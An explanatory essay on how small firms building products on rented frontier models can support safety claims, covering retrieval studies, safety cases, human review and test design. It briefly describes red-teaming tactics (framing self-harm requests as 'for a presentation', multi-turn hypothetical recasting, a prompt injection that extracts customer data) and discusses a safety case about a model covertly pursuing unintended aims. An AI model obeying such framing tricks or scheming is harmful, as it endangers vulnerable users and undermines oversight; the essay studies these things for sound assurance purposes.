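# Can small vendors building on frontier AI models credibly assure their own safety?

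## What a small vendor builds, and what it buys in

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text and writes a reply to whatever text it receives. Only a few companies train the most capable models. Many more firms, some of them tiny, rent one over the internet and build a specialised product around it, such as a health assistant, a legal research tool or a talking toy. The vendor is the firm that sells the product, and the provider is the company that trains the model, runs it for customers, or both. The application layer is everything the vendor adds around the model (instructions, documents, tools, filters, an interface, human staff).

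Customers who want to know whether the product is safe will ask the vendor, but much of the product belongs to the model provider, who can change it. The safety claims a small vendor can credibly make therefore depend on which parts it built and which it bought.

A hypothetical firm of eight people sells pharmacies an assistant that answers questions about medicines. It rents a snapshot, which is a model version the provider says it will not change, rather than using an alias, which is a model name the provider can point to a newer version at any time. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month. In 200 of them (1%), the right answer depends on a dangerous drug interaction. An assistant that got all 200 wrong and everything else right would still score 99%. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* (Elangovan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a real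 product of this kind, a medication-enquiry chatbot from Singapore.

### One question, from the counter and back

A pharmacist types a question. A customer takes simvastatin for her cholesterol, and a doctor has just prescribed her clarithromycin, an antibiotic. Can she take both? (She should not. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and the excess can destroy muscle tissue.)

The question goes first to the vendor's own software, which may filter out anything off-topic and then searches the vendor's documents for relevant passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) searches official guidelines by both meaning and keyword, and adds the best matches to the text sent to the model.

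The vendor's software now joins its standing instructions, the passages and the pharmacist's question into one long text. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the operation as

r = G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q)

where i is the instructions, Dₖ the k passages that the search found, q the question, ⊕ the joining, G the model and r the reply. The vendor composes everything inside the bracket except the question. It rents G.

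The text goes to the provider's servers, where software routes it to one of many machines. The model writes a reply one fragment at a time, choosing each partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The provider may run its own filters on both the incoming text and the reply. When the reply comes back, the vendor's software can check it again, for instance by confirming that it mentions both drugs, and then displays it with links to the source passages. The pharmacist reads it and decides what to tell the customer.

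A vendor may also buy in more than the model that answers. The pharmacy pipeline in *DrugRAG* (2025) uses three outside services for each reply. It first uses OpenAI's o3 to reason about the question, then sends that reasoning to a drug-information service, which returns up to 200 words of evidence. The answering model then receives the question with the evidence attached. The first two steps run entirely outside the answering model and require no change to it.

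### Model and system

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system. A model is a trained network and its weights, the numbers set during training. A system is a model placed in an application, with an interface, data, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. One model can underlie many systems with different risks.

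The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper from the US regulator of medical devices, notes that the same general-purpose model could underlie both a tool that identifies tumour tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The harms that matter also vary with the use. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a maker of aerospace parts, which may care little about hateful output but a lot about wrong technical answers, with a companion chatbot, where the priorities are reversed.

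A provider's safety tests on its model are weak evidence about a vendor's product. *SAGE* (2025) illustrates how the same self-harm test can give different results on a bare model and on a cooking assistant. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations test a model on isolated prompts and responses, and the scores often fail to predict how deployed products perform. Goh and colleagues, most of them at Singapore's government technology agency, instead test the whole application as a black box, through the same interface its users have.

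US regulators tentatively lean the same way. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) is a discussion paper and sets no policy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an approach in which the maker would test the final device as deployed, rather than the underlying model alone.

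### Who controls what

| Part of the product | Who controls it | In the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Vendor | The order to state any interaction first |
| Documents and search | Vendor | The drug leaflets, and which passages come up |
| Filters, interface and staff around the model | Vendor | The check that a reply mentions both drugs |
| Weights | Provider | What the model has learned about simvastatin |
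| The provider's safety filters | Provider | Whether a question about overdoses gets an answer |
| Serving software | Provider | Which machine runs the model, and how |
| Version lifetimes | Provider | The date on which the snapshot goes out of service |
| Access | Provider | Whether the firm's account works at all |

The items in the provider's rows can change without any action by the vendor. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address to which vendors send requests. When a provider offers a snapshot, it promises only to keep the model version fixed, so the safety policies and serving infrastructure may still change.

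*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) observes that each party typically sees only the components it manages, so usually nobody sees the whole chain. The vendor does not know how the provider trained the model, and the provider does not know what is in the vendor's leaflets. The FDA's digital health advisers wanted device makers to report error rates, hallucination rates (how often the model makes things up) and stress test results, but conceded that this may be difficult for a maker that relies on someone else's model.

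A vendor can be responsible for parts of its product that it doesn't control. Under the FDA's proposal, as Hall Render describes it, a device maker would still have to demonstrate the safety of its own device, even if the model provider filed confidential information about the model with the agency. Courts have also been unsympathetic to firms that deny responsibility for their chatbots. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) describes a case in which a Canadian airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares.

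Vendors know the use best, which is a reason to put the burden of safety on them. However, an article in Fast Company Middle East notes that a medical software firm cannot easily find weaknesses it inherits from a general-purpose model, and that safety duties for one party can change how much the others invest. This is a serious objection to making vendors solely responsible, but the pharmacy firm still has to answer for the product it sells today.

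### Where a failure can start

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the pharmacist that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe to take together. The error could have come from the application layer, the model, the interaction between the two, or the serving stack (the provider's machines and the software that runs the model on them).

The causes in the application layer are often ordinary mistakes. The firm may have loaded an outdated leaflet, or its search may have returned a passage about a different statin. Large companies make such mistakes too. Anthropic makes both the Claude models and Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to the product caused the complaints. Each change affected different traffic at different times, so users described very different symptoms.

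A vendor that buys in a model also gets its safety faults, and giving the model only safe documents may not fix them. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with passages from Wikipedia. One model, Zephyr, is a variant of another company's model without its safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of the questions without documents, and to 36.7% when the search returned only safe documents.

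The interaction of model and application layer is harder to foresee. In the same experiment Llama-3-8B, a model that refused nearly everything harmful by itself, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2% once it had documents to work from. Bad documents explain little of the rise. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful answers. With those sets the model answered unsafely 31.5% of the time, and with the safe sets 7.9% of the time:

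0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 9.2%

Safe documents account for about 7.5 of those 9.2 points, or 82% of the unsafe answers. Sometimes the model used harmless material in a harmful way, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. It also sometimes added dangerous knowledge of its own, although it was instructed to use only the documents.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested the possible causes separately. They gave five openly downloadable models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model was least safe with documents that contained the answer and safest with random ones, so a longer text is not enough by itself to make a model less safe. Compared with no documents, on-topic documents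 without the answer left the rate of unsafe responses the same or lower in three models, raised it slightly in Phi-4 and raised it more in Qwen-2.5. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe with relevant ones.

These rates don't carry over to the pharmacy assistant. Both studies count answers to requests that a model ought to refuse, not wrong advice to an honest pharmacist, and the models are mostly small or old. The effect also isn't universal, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe documents. But a vendor cannot infer the safety of a combination from the safety of its parts, so it has to test the combination. That may require the provider's permission. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

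*Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a model that had to turn a customer's description of her allergies and illnesses into search terms for a medicines database. When the database held several close matches, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model would pick the first one, pick none, or send the original wording unchanged. This step can go wrong even when the model is fluent and the database is correct.

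Failures in the serving stack can make a model's output worse even when neither the weights nor the vendor's work has changed. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that lowered the quality of Claude's output. One, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour, on 31 August 2025. The pharmacy firm averages about 28 conversations an hour, so a fault on that scale would affect four or five of them. Most likely none of those would be about a dangerous interaction, and the firm would have little chance of noticing the fault.

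These origins can look alike from outside. Chishti and colleagues had Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change in infrastructure, but concede that new weights, a modified safety policy or ordinary randomness can also produce such a shift, and that a vendor usually lacks the information to identify the cause.

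Sources disagree about how far anyone can assign blame. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, wants exactly one accountable party for each component. In its worked example, an attacker slips instructions into a chatbot's input and extracts customers' personal data. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform for keeping its tenants apart. The application developer is responsible for input checks and access controls, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. Neumann and Singh instead borrow the image of a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes off and the combination itself may be at fault.

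The retrieval experiments suggest that failures are hard to trace to a single component, but it is still possible to say who is accountable for them. The vendor is responsible for failures that arise from the interaction of the model, documents and instructions, because it chose that combination and is usually the only party able to test it before customers use it.

### What would make assurance credible

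Assurance means giving others good grounds for confidence that a product is safe enough for a stated use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, lists testing, auditability and conformity with policy as assurance practices. A vendor can present its grounds for confidence in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim. Assurance cannot provide certainty. Goh and colleagues warn that even a perfect test score does not imply zero risk, because models' answers vary, risks evolve and graders make mistakes. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) likewise uses a standard of "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.

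Whether such grounds deserve belief comes down to three questions:

1. Would the evidence have looked different if the product were unsafe?
2. Does the evidence describe the product that is running today?
3. Can someone with no stake in the answer check it?

Passing a test is stronger evidence of safety when an unsafe product would be likely to fail it. Suppose a buyer thinks the pharmacy assistant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe assistant would pass the firm's test 99% of the time. If an unsafe one would pass 90% of the time because the questions are easy, a pass raises the buyer's confidence that the assistant is safe from 50% to 52% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90)). If an unsafe one would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 95%, but the buyer couldn't tell from the certificate which case applied.

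Gemma-7B, another model in An and colleagues' experiment, seemed safe when given documents. But it also refused 22% of harmless questions, far more than any other model in the study, and was the worst at finding answers in the text. Much of its apparent safety was incompetence, which a count of unsafe answers could not reveal.

Evidence also becomes outdated when the product changes. Hall Render lists the parts of such a product that can change after launch: the model, the prompts, the retrieval, the guardrails, the logic that connects them and the user interface. The pharmacy firm's snapshot deals with only part of the first item. If the firm tested in March and replaced its leaflets in April, its March results are for a version that pharmacists no longer use.

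The pharmacist can check only one answer at a time, while the firm can check everything it chooses to record. All eight of the firm's people depend on the product for their salaries, so a buyer has reason to want an outside check even if they are acting in good faith. That check has to cover the right system. Hurel and colleagues distinguish third-party evaluation of a model from an assessment of whether a deployed system meets the requirements of its sector. An outside laboratory could examine the provider's model carefully without ever testing the pharmacy assistant.

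## Writing a safety claim the vendor can support

Before anyone can test the pharmacy assistant, the firm has to decide exactly what it claims. "Our assistant is safe" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify a harm, so no particular wrong answer would refute it. It also has no date, so a good result from two years ago supports it as much as one from this morning.

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, expect a safety claim to define the property (what counts as safe), the system, the environment in which it runs and the period for which the claim is valid. They took these expectations from guidance for older safety-critical industries. A vendor should add who the users are and what rate of failure it tolerates. The pharmacy firm's full claim might then read:

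> When a pharmacist asks in English about two medicines that our leaflets cover, and the pair is on our list of dangerous interactions, the assistant will fail to warn against the combination in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. This claim applies to configuration 14, which we recorded on 1 March. The claim expires on 31 May, or as soon as anything in that configuration changes.

The claim still needs to define "warn", for example as telling the customer in the first two sentences not to take both drugs. Otherwise the firm could count a mention of muscle pain in the last line of a reply as a warning. Google DeepMind left a similar gap in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause "severe harm" in a particular way but did not define the term. External reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties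 from a single incident.

The claim should name the users because a pharmacist may notice an odd answer about simvastatin, while a customer at home probably wouldn't. The other conditions make the claim easier to support, but a vendor can abuse them to exclude dangerous conversations. If 50 of the 200 such conversations each month involve a herbal remedy or a third drug, the claim leaves out a quarter of them. A buyer should ask what share of dangerous conversations the claim leaves out.

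The tolerated rate is the hardest part to choose. One failure in 100 would mean two missed warnings a month. If pharmacists catch nine in ten of those from their own knowledge, one will get past them every five months. If they have come to trust the assistant and catch only half, one a month will. So the firm can't defend its 1% without saying how much it relies on the pharmacist. A stricter rate also needs more testing: 1 in 100 takes about 300 test cases without a failure, and 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

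The firm could instead claim that the assistant is no worse than the interaction checker the pharmacy already uses. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that evaluators often judge AI systems against human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. This comparison avoids an argument about how many missed interactions are acceptable, but the pharmacy may never have measured how many its existing checker misses.

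Configuration 14 records everything that shapes a reply: the model snapshot and its settings, the instructions, the leaflets, the search, the filters and the interface. The firm can't keep all of this fixed, because the provider controls part of it. Lee and colleagues contrast such products with aircraft software, which doesn't change after certification. The firm should therefore state as an assumption of the claim that the provider keeps the snapshot unchanged.

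The expiry date limits how long the firm can rely on old results. The external reviewers also want a safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The pharmacy firm could promise to withdraw its claim after six confirmed misses in one month. An assistant that missed exactly 1% would produce six or more misses in about one month out of sixty, so the rule would seldom raise a false alarm.

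### The argument beneath the claim

A safety case connects the claim to the evidence. In the scheme that Lee and colleagues use, a claim is a statement, true or false, about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is the rule that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims split into smaller ones until each is small enough to check, which gives the case the shape of a tree. The pharmacy firm's tree might look like this:

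- The assistant misses fewer than 1 in 100 listed interactions, in configuration 14, until 31 May.
  - The search fails to find the right leaflet passage in at most 3 cases in 1,000. Evidence: search logs from the test questions.
  - With the right passage to work from, the model omits the warning in at most 5 cases in 1,000. Evidence: replies that a pharmacist has graded.
  - The firm's own software loses or hides a warning in at most 1 case in 1,000. Evidence: ordinary software tests.
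  - The list contains every interaction dangerous enough to matter. Evidence: an outside pharmacist's comparison with standard reference works.
  - The product that pharmacists are using is configuration 14. Evidence: the change log, and repeated checks on the model.

The firm supports its main claim by adding the three failure rates: 0.3% + 0.5% + 0.1% = 0.9%, just under the limit. This is valid if every missed warning starts in the search, the model or the firm's software. But the parts may behave differently together, as they did in An and colleagues' retrieval experiments, so the firm also has to test whole conversations. The separate figures are most useful when that test goes badly, because they show which part to repair.

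Safety engineers call an objection a "defeater" if it would overturn a claim if true. One defeater here is that the firm's staff wrote the test questions and spelled every drug name correctly, while busy pharmacists make spelling mistakes. Another is that the leaflets use generic names while customers bring in boxes with brand names. In an honest case, the firm lists such objections and answers each one, or admits that it can't yet.

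### Why the provider's safety documents do not transfer

The pharmacy firm can gather most of this evidence itself, but it knows little about the model. A component safety case from the provider would save a lot of work. This is a safety case for one part, written so that the part's buyer can build on it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to use an existing document as a component safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.

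RobotCorp is an invented company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to speed up development with a coding agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 and writes and submits software. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played the company's experts and decision-makers over twelve weeks. They started from DeepMind's safety case, which argued that Gemini 2.5 lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

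The case was of little use to RobotCorp because DeepMind had made its claim about the model's use inside Google, where it could assume that supervision existed and worked. A customer gets the model without Google's supervision, so the assumption may be false for the customer.

The harm threshold in DeepMind's claim was also far too high. RobotCorp would not accept a loss above $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty. The reviewers put the financial threshold for "severe harm" at $1 billion, so the model could cause almost a hundred times RobotCorp's maximum loss without contradicting the claim. Even the faulty software release that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 would fall below that threshold. A pharmacy firm has to worry about far smaller harms, such as muscle damage in one customer.

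Finally, the case had unresolved objections, some from DeepMind's own researchers and others from the external reviewers. DeepMind had reasoned that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. The reviewers replied that ordinary errors can do it, and pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant its case to cover mistakes. That may be the worst mismatch for the pharmacy firm, because it fears a mistake about simvastatin.

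The trial is limited as evidence. RobotCorp is fictional, and Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both the trial and the external review, so the trial does not independently confirm the review's objections. The $1 billion threshold comes from the reviewers, not DeepMind. DeepMind's case concerned its own internal use, and the reviewers were unsure whether it had informed a real deployment decision or was only a research exercise. But the mismatch of settings doesn't depend on any of this. The reviewers also found the case unusually explicit for a public safety justification of such models, so a vendor is unlikely to do better with a typical one.

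RobotCorp had to write its own claim. Barrett and colleagues put the probability that the coding agent would cause unacceptable harm over the next three months at less than 1 in 10,000. They defined the configuration as the model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changed, the company would have to revalidate the agent before it could add code to the product again. They divided the permitted risk between branches, as the pharmacy firm divides its 1%, allowing 1 in 20,000 for harm from human malice and 1 in 20,000 for everything else.

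Even so, the team did not produce a case for using the agent. Most of the evidence in its tree is marked "to be gathered". The team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on controls and evidence. A real vendor should be prepared for the same outcome, since an honest attempt at a safety case may show that the claim has no support yet.

Reading someone else's safety case carefully also takes a lot of work. The external review of DeepMind's case took six people about four person-months for a single round of comments, which is half of all the work the eight-person pharmacy firm can do in a month.

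### What suppliers provide in other industries

Barrett and colleagues recommend that model providers accept that their models will become parts of other people's systems, and supply a component safety case with each model. The case would state the assumptions behind the provider's safety claim and the duties those assumptions place on the buyer. It would describe how the model fails and give reliability figures, so that the buyer can judge how much each failure matters. It would also identify the configuration that was evaluated, so that the buyer can tell when a change has made the results obsolete. Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available, and they call this a major structural problem for a technology that so many businesses are building on.

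Established engineering standards provide precedents. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual for any part that a supplier offers as compliant. An annex in the standard's software volume covers this manual and is normative, meaning it is a requirement rather than advice (IEC, 2010). The railway signalling standard EN 50129 has an equivalent, called "safety application conditions".

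The car industry's version is the closest to the vendor's problem. Under ISO 26262, a "safety element out of context" is a part, such as a microcontroller, that a supplier develops without knowing which system it will end up in. According to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, the supplier assumes safety requirements and a setting, builds the part to meet them, and documents the assumptions in the safety manual. The buyer must then check that the assumed requirements match those of its own system and that its system meets every assumption of use. If either check fails, the buyer has to add safety measures or find another part. It must also follow the manual's instructions and justify any departure. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, documentation from the chip maker Microchip, likewise requires the system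 integrator to verify and fulfil all the assumptions.

Suppose a provider wrote such a manual for Llama-3-8B, the model that became much less safe when An and colleagues gave it documents. A component case based on tests of the model alone would need the condition "without retrieved documents", and the pharmacy assistant would break that condition every time it searched its leaflets. The firm would learn before launch that the provider's result didn't apply to its product.

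The comparison with car parts is weak in one respect, though. ZVEI notes that a bought-in part often has functions the buyer doesn't need, and that the buyer must make sure its application never uses them. With a microcontroller, engineers can monitor which functions the software calls. A language model can write poetry, give legal advice and discuss overdoses, but it has no separate function for each that the pharmacy firm could avoid calling. If a model's safety depends on the system around it, as Lee and colleagues also argue, the firm could use a component case to decide what to test, but it would still have to run the tests.

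One set of rules for medical software puts the work of managing outside components on the buyer. The international standard IEC 62304 covers "software of unknown provenance", which LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304* describes as existing components without adequate records of their development. According to MedDeviceGuide, the maker of a medical device must name every such component and its version, and plan how to manage changes to it. The maker must also specify what the device needs the component to do, and review the component's known faults. These duties vary with the software's safety class.

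The pharmacy firm could follow this routine even if no regulator treated its assistant as a medical device. It can name the model snapshot it uses, plan for a replacement, and write down what it needs from the model, such as repeating any drug interaction mentioned in the passages it receives. It could review known faults only if the provider disclosed them, and a fault list for one snapshot may be useless for the next.

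### Resting the claim on the vendor's own parts

A vendor with no component safety case to build on can base its claim more on the parts it controls. RobotCorp's case included physical limits on the robot that would protect a worker because no code from the agent could override them.

For the pharmacy firm, the equivalent is a lookup table of drug interactions. The firm's own software recognises the drug names in the question and checks the pair against the table. If there is a match, it shows a fixed warning and withholds the model's reply, so that the pharmacist doesn't see a reassuring answer below the warning. The firm can test this software thoroughly, and the results remain valid when the provider changes the model.

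Suppose the lookup fails to recognise a name in 2% of dangerous questions, and the model by itself misses 3%. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of cases, or about one missed warning every eight months. But a question about "her cholesterol tablet and the new antibiotic" could cause both to fail. If the model misses every case that the lookup misses, the combined rate is 2%, or four missed warnings a month, and the firm's 1% claim is false. The firm has to count the cases in which both fail, because testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how often their failures overlap.

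Fixed limits work best when the vendor can list the dangers in advance. A vendor can list dangerous drug pairs, but not every way a teenager might reveal that she is in trouble. To detect those conversations, it needs a classifier, a separate program that estimates whether a conversation belongs to a risky category. The vendor controls the classifier only if it holds a copy and runs it on machines it manages. A classifier rented from a model provider can change outside the vendor's control, just as the main model can.

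Classifiers also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the real ones when dangerous conversations are rare. If a classifier caught 95% of the pharmacy firm's 200 dangerous conversations each month and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 19,800, it would flag 190 dangerous conversations and 990 harmless ones. Only 16% of the alerts would be real, and the classifier would miss ten dangerous conversations. Someone has to review all 1,180 alerts, so the safety claim also depends on the reviewers.

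### How such safeguards did in mental health apps

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) is a rare comparison of products with different safeguards. Between January and April 2026, researchers at the American non-profit, which rates technology for families, posed as users aged 8 to 15 and had over 3,100 exchanges with five apps. The conversations covered 13 conditions and concerns, including eating disorders, psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts. Only three apps received scores, because Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores during or just after the testing. The ratings apply to whole products, regardless of who trained the underlying models.

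Sonar and Alongside, which schools provide to their pupils, were rated minimal and low risk. At Sonar, a trained person sends every message, and the AI only suggests replies, supplies background and flags concerns. Alongside lets pupils talk to a chatbot, but clinicians write its prompts and the app alerts school staff when a pupil seems to be at risk. After 60 messages in three hours, the app also closes the chat and directs the pupil to emergency numbers, a fixed limit that a small vendor could easily copy. When the researchers simulated crises in the two products, a person called the guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

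Wysa, a consumer app with more than six million users, received an "unacceptable" rating. When a tester described vomiting to feel better, the app asked how often she did so when upset and offered breathing exercises. It started its crisis procedure for eating disorders only when a tester named a laxative.

Some of Wysa's failures were in its safeguards. When the app detected a possible crisis, it showed a menu that included the option "You misunderstood". Testers who chose it could move on to a new topic without further assessment. The app also lost a safety plan that a tester had made earlier the same day. A vendor can fix a menu or a storage fault without help from a model provider, but that control is of little use if the vendor never tests the safeguard with users who behave like frightened teenagers.

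Wysa also shows why a safety claim has to say which users it covers. Dozens of peer-reviewed papers discuss the app, and the FDA has given it a special designation for use with adults who have chronic pain and depression. According to Common Sense Media, most of that evidence concerns specific groups of adults, but the app accepts users from the age of 13. The company also runs a separate service for young people that has human oversight, but it offers this service only through institutions, and the researchers did not test it.

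Common Sense Media attributes the gap between the products to their use of people and professional care, not to better technology. The AI in the school products also missed warning signs, but someone was there to catch them. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of human staff. The school apps also ask for a pupil's age and have a school to notify, whereas Wysa requires no login, so even an attentive employee would have had no guardian to call. The few simulated crises show that a 15-minute response is possible, but a claim about how often it happens would need many more tests. Common Sense Media takes money from industry, including makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, but says that companies don't influence its tests or scores.

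People can act only on the information that reaches them. Alongside's system labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor who relied on the label could have missed a pupil in crisis. Common Sense Media also found that the app did not consistently alert schools to signs of an eating disorder. Alongside replied that it had changed the system so that such disclosures reach the school immediately, but the researchers have not confirmed the change. Similarly, if the pharmacy firm sent only flagged conversations to a reviewer, the reviewer would never see the ten dangerous conversations that its classifier missed each month.

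### What human review costs

Most of the cost of human review comes from keeping a reviewer available. If each of the pharmacy firm's 1,180 monthly alerts takes three minutes to review, the work comes to 59 hours. But a pharmacist with a customer at the counter needs an answer immediately, so the firm has to staff every hour the pharmacies are open. If they open twelve hours a day for 26 days a month, that is 312 hours. Covering them takes two full-time employees, a quarter of the firm's staff, who spend four-fifths of their time waiting for alerts.

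Staffing a post day and night is harder still. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A mental health service can hardly avoid covering these hours. Sonar told Common Sense Media that 77% of its young users use the service late at night or early in the morning.

Sonar spreads the cost by having each coach handle about 15 active conversations on average, and 30 or more in a busy hour. Its coaches have at least a degree in psychology, social work or a similar field, and complete 40 to 60 hours of training before they start. Licensed clinicians monitor conversations in real time and step in when a case is too difficult for a coach. An eight-person firm could not build such a service for one product unless the product was expensive or the firm shared the service with others.

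The vendor could also hand part of the work to the customer. Alongside relies on school counsellors to respond to its alerts, and the pharmacy firm could rely on the pharmacist. Like the car-parts supplier, the vendor would then have to write down its assumptions of use, and the buyer would have to meet them. Common Sense Media advises parents to ask the school who receives the alerts and what happens after hours. If nobody reads weekend alerts until Monday, the vendor's claim doesn't hold at that school.

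Reviewers can also become less effective over time without anyone noticing. Common Sense Media warns that Sonar's coaches may start approving the AI's suggestions without really judging them. If 99 suggestions in 100 are good, a coach who approves everything is right 99% of the time and gets through the queue faster than a careful colleague. With 30 conversations in an hour, a coach has an average of two minutes for each, although Sonar says that only some need attention at any moment. Reviewers who see many false alarms learn the opposite habit of dismissing alerts. A pharmacy reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 84% of the time. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case list automation bias (too much trust in a machine's output), alert fatigue and time pressure among the predictable failures of human oversight.

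Common Sense Media recommends teaching coaches the AI's typical errors, rewarding those who catch them and reviewing the logs. A vendor can also measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding known ones to the review queue. If the pharmacy firm adds 50 wrong drafts a month and its reviewers catch 45, it can report a 90% catch rate in its safety case. If three months later they catch only 35, the firm has to lower the figure, and perhaps withdraw the claim, even though neither the model nor the software has changed.

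## Testing the product and reading the results

The pharmacy firm claims that its assistant misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the listed interactions. To test that claim, it needs a collection of cases (a test suite), a way to grade the replies, and an idea of how much a good score would prove.

### Building the suite

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that vendors first list the ways people will use the product and what could go wrong in each, then test most where the harm would be worst. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, worked this way. It treated wrong emissions figures as the top risk and also planned for people who might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions.

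The pharmacy firm's worst hazard is a missed drug interaction. Its other hazards are a wrong dose for a child, an invented leaflet passage, and a false warning that makes a customer stop a medicine she needs. To catch false warnings, the test suite needs harmless drug pairs as well as dangerous ones, because an assistant that warned against every combination would pass every test on dangerous pairs.

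A pharmacist should write the first test cases, because she knows which interactions people overlook and what an acceptable warning sounds like. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired companies using AI applications with specialist testing firms. According to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

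Past incidents supply test cases that an expert might not think of. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and his own review missed them because the names looked real. The vendor of a legal research tool can turn this into a test that looks up every citation in a reply. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects such incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts. Of the 36 that the public can verify, 53% were discovered only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. That percentage is rough because the sample is small, a single independent researcher collected it, and failures that nobody noticed can't appear in a public record.

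The firm's logs contain the misspellings, brand names and vague descriptions that its staff might leave out of questions they write themselves. A random sample of conversations would preserve this mixture, but only 1 conversation in 100 involves a dangerous interaction, so a sample of 1,000 would yield about ten useful cases. Searching the logs for known drug names finds many more, but it misses every conversation in which the search doesn't recognise the name, and those are probably the hardest. The firm therefore needs conversations from both the random sample and the search.

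Many failures appear only over several messages. A pharmacist might ask about the dose of simvastatin, then about side effects, and mention clarithromycin only in her fifth message, and the assistant might fail to warn her that the two drugs interact. Or it might give the correct warning, then withdraw it when she replies that the patient's doctor says it's fine. IMDA notes that fixed question sets are poorly suited to such conversations, and recommends adding testers who respond to the product's answers.

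Some testers should be hostile. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. In one test they asked for harmful information about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, and then added "This is for a presentation". In another they used scripts of 9 and 11 turns that recast questions about suicide and self-harm as hypothetical or academic. Similarly, a tester for the pharmacy firm could pose as a pharmacist to learn a lethal dose.

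Public collections of attacks are a cheap place to start, but they aren't written for the product being tested. IMDA describes how the testing company Advai examined CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks possible scams. Advai used several hundred published attack prompts, then added 386 that people had written for this service, including doctored content and scam-style messages. IMDA judges the tailored prompts essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

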